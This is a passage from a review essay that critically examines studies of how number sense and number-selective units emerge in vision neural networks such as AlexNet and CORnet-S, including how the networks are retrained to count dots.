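Cho and colleagues tracked angle and overlap through training in AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNets trained in different ways began from matched random weights. Most moved towards larger angles and lower overlap, but those trained on shuffled labels or noise ended with smaller angles and more overlap than they began with. Training can therefore increase or reduce the separation present at the start, depending on the images and labels used.

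*Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks* (Testolin, Zou and McClelland, 2020) gives a more detailed time course, although its networks were much smaller and were not classifiers. The networks learned to reconstruct pictures of 30 by 30 pixels, and a readout then judged whether a display had more or fewer items than a reference number, 8 or 16. The researchers summarised the readout's precision by the Weber fraction, w, the standard deviation of the noise on a logarithmic number scale. For the readout to be right 84% of the time, a display needs about five times as many items as the reference number when w is 1.6, but only 35% more when w is 0.3.

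Before training, the networks had a w of about 1.6, close to the 1.5 that the researchers estimated for newborn babies. After 2.8 million pictures, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, within the range reported for adults. Most of the improvement came early. The curve that fitted best has the form

w = a(1 + x)^(−b)

where x is the amount of experience, a is the starting value and b sets the speed of improvement. For one training set, a was 1.49 and b was 0.56. The curve falls from 1.49 to 1.01 over the first unit of experience, to 0.55 after five units and to 0.24 after 25.

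Children's precision follows a similar curve, but this is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Testolin, Zou and McClelland point out that learning in general typically progresses quickly at first and then levels off over a long period.

They also compared two training sets that differed in how often each number appeared. In one, every number from 1 to 32 was equally common and varied independently of total area. For the other, they took the boxes that mark objects in real photographs and redrew them as white rectangles on black. Most of these pictures had only a few items, though some had as many as 56. Networks trained on either set improved along similar curves, but those trained on the set from photographs ended up less precise. Photographs may therefore be a rather poor source of experience with larger numbers, which would also affect a classifier trained on ImageNet.

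### Editing the responses directly

Comparisons between training methods cannot show that angle or overlap itself affects a readout, because training changes many other things. Cho and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the responses of twelve trained networks. When they changed the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction, larger angles made removing one quantity less damaging to a fixed readout of the other, but hardly changed the accuracy of new readouts.

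For overlap, they moved each response towards or away from the average for its combination of number and proportion:

new response = average + a × (old response − average)

They applied this only within the directions for number and proportion, with values of a from 0.25 to 4. At 0.25, each cloud shrinks to a quarter of its width, while the averages and the angle stay the same. More overlap made the readouts less accurate and increased the damage from removing the other quantity.

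Some improvement in accuracy was almost guaranteed, which makes that result less informative. To edit a response, even to a test picture, the researchers had to know which combination of number and proportion the picture showed. Moving the response towards the correct average therefore gave the readout information about the answer. The angle result does not have this problem, because the researchers fitted that change on other pictures and applied it to the test pictures without using their labels.

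The training comparisons mostly agree with the angle result for number. Removing the proportion directions raised the average error in number by less in networks with larger angles: 3.2 dots in the untrained AlexNet, 2.0 after ordinary ImageNet training, 1.1 after SimCLR on photographs and 0.7 after SimCLR on shaders. Readouts of proportion did not become more independent in the same way. Removing the number direction raised their error by 0.26 steps before training, 0.34 after ordinary training and 0.36 after shader training.

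These measures describe whole populations of units, so they do not show whether any unit prefers a particular number. A network could separate number from proportion perfectly with units whose responses only rise or fall as number increases. Cho and colleagues reported shares of number-selective units only for the untrained AlexNet and the ordinary classifier. Running the selection test on the shuffled-label and SimCLR networks would show whether labels or photographs affect the tuned units.

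### Why visual learning might carry number

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* suggests that a number sense emerges when a network learns to separate objects from their background. A system has to divide a scene into units before it can tell how many there are, and training to recognise objects in photographs should encourage that division. This fits the finding that trained networks do much better than untrained ones on realistic scenes.

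But the study's readout failed on noise-filled objects against black, which should have been easy to separate from the background, and the researchers concluded that separation could not explain its performance. The readout alone may have caused that failure, but separation also cannot explain the benefit of shader training, because geometric patterns need not contain distinct objects and dots on a plain background are already easy to separate. Separation explains number in scenes better than number in dot displays.

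The number of different categories in a picture is unlikely to be the source of the signal. Several objects might also activate several categories at once, so that the category scores indirectly reflect the number of objects. The number decoded from the network should then be higher for four different objects than for four dogs. However, the same study found no significant difference in decoding between pictures with objects from one category and pictures with objects from several.

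Another explanation is that number is an efficient way to describe an image. Zorzi and Testolin favour generative learning, in which a network's only task is to build an internal model of its input. A network that has to redraw a picture of twelve squares from a compressed code will do badly if the code doesn't preserve the number of squares.

In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025), D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues tested the effect of limiting how much information a network's code could hold. They trained networks to reconstruct pictures of 1 to 50 squares, with capacities from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated that recording the exact position and size of 50 squares takes at least 511 nats. A linear readout of the code missed the number of squares by an average of 5.08 at the smallest capacity and 1.71 at the largest, compared with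 0.80 for a network that also had number labels during training. The responses of most units in the high-capacity code rose or fell steadily with number, so efficient coding did not require units with a preferred number.

This is good evidence that reconstruction can produce a number signal, but the pictures contained little except squares that varied in number, size and position. Photographs vary in many other ways, and a compressed code might drop number to keep something more useful. *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (Wever and Runia, 2018) trained a reconstruction network on pictures that included photographs with zero to four or more prominent objects. A readout from this network had a mean average precision of 44.4%, compared with 22.8% for chance and 78.6% for a network trained on the number labels. For pictures of one object, the readout scored only 49.0%, compared with 46.5%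 for chance.

Even that modest result was not entirely free of category labels. Wever and Runia judged how well a photograph had been reconstructed by comparing the original and the copy using features from VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. More importantly, an object classifier does not have to reconstruct anything and can discard whatever does not help with the label. Efficient coding therefore explains sensitivity to number better in networks trained to reconstruct images than in classifiers.

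Representing number is more directly useful in some training tasks. Kondapaneni and Perona (2020), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, modelled a learner that picks up and places small objects and learns to predict actions. Its representation of number extended far beyond the three objects in its training scenes. Although they describe the task as unrelated to number, placing an object adds one to the scene and picking one up removes one, so the difference in number is a useful clue to the action that has no equivalent in ImageNet labels.

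A more general explanation best fits the results across training methods. Learning produces better local features, and the rest of the network combines them into a signal that varies with number. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* notes that centre-surround filters, whose summed activity can carry a number signal, commonly develop when networks learn without labels, whether or not the pictures contain dots. Shader images would help a network learn such filters, but random noise would not, because it has no stable edges or shapes.

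An experiment by Testolin, Zou and McClelland supports this explanation. When both layers of their network had random weights, w was about 1.6. When they trained the first layer and left the second random, w fell to about 0.37, close to the values for fully trained networks. Most of the improvement thus came from the features learned by the first layer. However, the number of rectangles varied across the training pictures, so the first layer may have learned features particularly suited to counting them.

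The shuffled-label network is the hardest case for this explanation, because it trained on photographs full of edges and shapes but lost most of its number signal. Its early layers may have learned good filters that later layers then used to memorise labels. Measuring the number signal in every layer would test this. If the early layers separate number and proportion as well as those of an ordinary classifier, the signal is lost in later layers. If they are already worse, training on photographs was not enough to produce useful features, and the explanation would have to specify which kinds of training are.

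## Training the classifier further on number

An object classifier trained further on number might build on its existing number-selective units or replace them. Training a readout on frozen units cannot show which happens, because those units don't change. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) took a classifier trained on ImageNet, trained the whole network to label displays of 1 to 9 dots, and compared each unit's preferred number before and after this training.

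### Teaching an object classifier to label dots

The network is a modified version of CORnet-S, an object classifier designed to resemble the primate visual system. Its four layers have about 200,000, 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000 units. Recurrent connections pass a layer's output back through the same layer, and the researchers recorded the responses after the last pass.

Mistry and colleagues call the layers V1, V2, V3 and IPS, the last after the intraparietal sulcus, a fold of parietal cortex where physiologists have found number neurons in monkeys. In CORnet-S, the last two layers are named V4 and IT, after areas of the object pathway. The starting weights came from CORnet-S, so the "IPS" layer was a renamed object-recognition layer until number training began.

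The 36,000 training images showed dots of one random colour on a background of another. They came in eight display conditions, which combined two settings each for dot size, total area and convex hull, so that no single property rose with number in all eight. The network had nine outputs, one for each number.

Before number training, the network was correct on 13.1% of 7,200 new images, where chance was 11%. Accuracy rose to 77.0% after one pass through the training images, 97.5% after five and 99.6% after 50. The starting score is little evidence of what the object classifier represented. Its original output layer had 1,000 categories, so the nine-way layer must have been new, and an untrained layer would score near chance however much information the units below it carried. A readout trained on the frozen last layer would have been a fairer baseline.

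### How many units kept their preferred number

Mistry and colleagues called a unit number-sensitive if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01). They called a number-sensitive unit selective if its response did not also vary significantly with display condition. They do not mention the interaction between number and display condition, which the 2019 test also checked, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the original 9.6%.

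Before number training, 97% of the units in the last layer were number-sensitive but only 6% were selective. In V1, 47% were sensitive and 27% selective. V1, the earliest layer, had the largest share of number-sensitive units with no detected effect of display condition, probably because the extra scatter in units with small receptive fields means the test fails to detect such effects.

The table shows what happened to the selective units after 50 passes of number training:

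| Layer | Selective before | Kept preferred number | Switched to another number | No longer selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 27% of layer | 14.5% | 19% | 66% |
| V2 | 29% | 17.2% | 27% | 56% |
| V3 | 13% | 6.1% | 23% | 71% |
| IPS | 6% | 2.9% | 17% | 80% |

Under the looser definition, almost no number-sensitive unit in the last layer stopped responding to number, but 86% came to prefer a different number. Most of the original preferences disappeared early in training, and after that the surviving share stayed roughly stable. Turnover continued, however, and at any point in training more than half of each layer's selective units were transient, meaning they had neither kept their original preference nor acquired their final one.

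In every layer, units that were selective for number before training were somewhat more likely than other units to be selective afterwards. In the last layer, 20% of the originally selective units were still selective, for the same number or another, while 14% of the other units became selective. The corresponding figures are 34% and 27% in V1, 44% and 31% in V2, and 29% and 23% in V3.

Few units in the last layer kept their preferred number. Of those that stayed selective there, about 15% had the same preferred number as before, compared with the 11% expected if preferences were reassigned at random among nine equally common numbers. In V1 the share was about 43%, but this may not reflect real preservation. If the responses of most V1 units rise or fall steadily with number, nearly all of these units will appear to prefer either one or nine, and random reassignment would produce a match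 about half the time.

Units became selective for number in all four layers, but the total grew mainly in V3 and IPS. In the last layer, the selective share rose from 6% to an estimated 14%. Only 0.5% of units in that layer became selective after not responding to number before. Most of the newly selective units had already responded to both number and display condition, and training made them less dependent on display condition.

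Mistry and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other training algorithms and found similar turnover. They did not train the network on a different property of the same pictures, such as the colour of the dots. Switching from photographs to dots changes the inputs to every layer, and any prolonged training on dots might change the preferences. Training on colour would show how much of the turnover comes from learning number.

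### Removing the units that kept their preference

The researchers then cut the connections between the output layer and the last-layer units that had kept their original preference. Accuracy was still 99.7%. When they cut the connections from all the other units instead, accuracy fell to 25%. They concluded that units arising from object training "do not form an essential foundation for numerical cognition".

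Under the strict definition, this experiment removed only about 44 units (2.9% of 6% of about 25,000), and a network could probably lose any 44 units from a layer of that size without harm. The result under the looser definition is better evidence, because the surviving units made up about 13% of the layer, or some 3,300 units, and removing them did not reduce accuracy either. Removing an equal number of other units would show whether the surviving units mattered less than average or whether the layer could lose any group of that size without harm.

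Neither version tests whether the original units helped the network learn number. The researchers made the cuts in networks that had already learned it, and units that had switched preference stayed connected. Testing whether the network needs the original units for learning would require silencing them before number training and keeping them silent throughout.

### What changed along with accuracy

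Tuning in the last layer became much sharper after number training. The average width of the tuning curves, measured as the standard deviation of a fitted Gaussian, fell from 9.1 dots, which is wider than the whole tested range, to 2.47. A unit with the original width still gives 95% of its maximum response three dots away from its peak, compared with 48% for a unit with the new width.

The units' order of preference also became more consistent across the eight display conditions, with agreement rising from 0.34 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means an identical order in every condition. Both the share of selective units and their sharpness increased in this network, unlike in crows trained on number.

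To find out which changes went with better performance, Mistry and colleagues compared several measures with accuracy over the first ten passes. Only measures from the last layer were related to it:

| Measure in the last layer | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sharpness of the tuning curves | 0.83 |
| Distance between the layer's average responses to different numbers | 0.81 |
| New or switched units, as a share of all number-sensitive units | 0.80 |

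The share of selective units did not predict accuracy, which supports the NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wu's paper who doubted that the share matters. The positive correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is based on ten points from a single training run. Any quantity that rises quickly and then levels off will correlate with accuracy over the same period, whether or not it contributes to accuracy.

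Mistry and colleagues measured the distances with multidimensional scaling, which places the nine average responses on a plane so that similar responses lie close together. After training, the numbers formed an arch, with one axis following number and the other following distance from five. The researchers compared the second axis to children's use of a midpoint when placing numbers on a line. But this method commonly produces an arch for any ordered series in which distant items are all about equally different. If that explains this arch, five lies at the top only because it is halfway between one and nine.

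### Training on number from the start

Zhang and Wu trained their network, which followed the 2019 design, directly on number, using 9,600 images, 200 for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set. They trained it to choose among 16 separate labels rather than give a graded estimate, a choice one NeurIPS reviewer found poorly justified. Separate labels give the network no indication that 16 is closer to 18 than to 2.

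The network reached 95.6% accuracy on new images of the same types. In its last layer, 68.4% of units were number-selective, and about 60% still passed the selection test with 100 images per combination. So many passed because eight dots had the label "8" in all three stimulus sets during training, so a response that differed between the sets didn't help the network and could cause errors. But the selection test compares these same display types, and ignoring the differences between them is much narrower than ignoring everything except number.

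When Zhang and Wu made the dots vary 50% more in size, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and the share of selective units dropped to zero as they added images. But the network still labelled most displays of up to four dots correctly, and the units that preferred 1, 2 or 4 kept a clear tuning peak, while tuning to larger numbers broke down.

Brandes and colleagues found a similar limit with pictures of everyday objects. Their number-trained networks did worse on unfamiliar objects, and the drop in performance was greatest in the last two convolutional layers. Those layers seem to adapt most closely to the training pictures.

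### A code for exact number

A network can learn number without developing units that each prefer one number. In *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models*, Celestino Creatore, Silvester Sabathiel and Trygve Solstad taught exact number to a convolutional network of the kind used to classify natural objects and to a deep belief network, which learns to generate its own input. Both kinds of network were already known to develop approximate number discrimination.

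The deep belief network, with its monotonic units, stayed approximate, while the convolutional network's thermometer-like code gave near-perfect accuracy. An idealised version of that code looks like this:

| Unit marks the step | 1 dot | 2 dots | 3 dots | 4 dots | 5 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
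| From 4 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of dots equals the number of active units plus one. Each added dot switches one more unit fully on, so the step from 16 to 17 can be as clear as the step from 1 to 2, unlike with bell-shaped tuning.

The selection test cannot distinguish this code from number neurons. A step unit that ignores display type would pass the test and appear to prefer some number above its step. The few selective units in Brandes and colleagues' number-trained network may not have been true number detectors either. All 19 preferred 28 or 30, and most preferred 30, the largest number tested. Units whose responses rise steadily with number would appear to have the same preference. The network was best at classifying small numbers, so those 19 units cannot explain its performance.

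### Starting point or overwritten pattern

This kind of network also overwrites number skills it was explicitly trained on, so overwriting does not prove that the original units were useless. Strock, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, trained the network design used by Mistry and colleagues first to compare dot displays, then to compare dots with handwritten numerals, and finally to compare numerals. During the last stage, its accuracy at comparing dots fell from above 94% to around 75% (chance is 50%).

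The order of the numbers survived that loss. Strock and colleagues found that the positions of dots and numerals along the main number direction in the last layer's responses were still correlated at 0.96. Mistry and colleagues found that the order of numbers changed less from one pass to the next in a whole layer's responses than in single units. A layer can evidently preserve the order of numbers even when its units change how they respond to them.

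Training on objects does not seem to be necessary for learning number, since Zhang and Wu describe no training on photographs before their network learned number. *Personalized deep neural networks reveal mechanisms of math learning disabilities in children* describes networks adapted from CORnet-S that learned addition and subtraction without its ImageNet weights, which the researchers left out partly to reduce any initial bias. But networks with random weights also contain number-selective units, so training from scratch does not show how a network would learn without such units.

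The evidence suggests that number training overwrites the original tuning in the last layer. Units that were number-selective before this training were slightly more likely than others to be selective afterwards, but their new preferred numbers were nearly unrelated to their old ones. If object training gives later number learning a starting point, it probably does so through general visual features and the widespread, display-dependent sensitivity to number, rather than through the few units that passed the selection test. Mistry and colleagues' network reached 77% after a single pass, which would support this if the same network learned more slowly from random weights, but they did not report that comparison.
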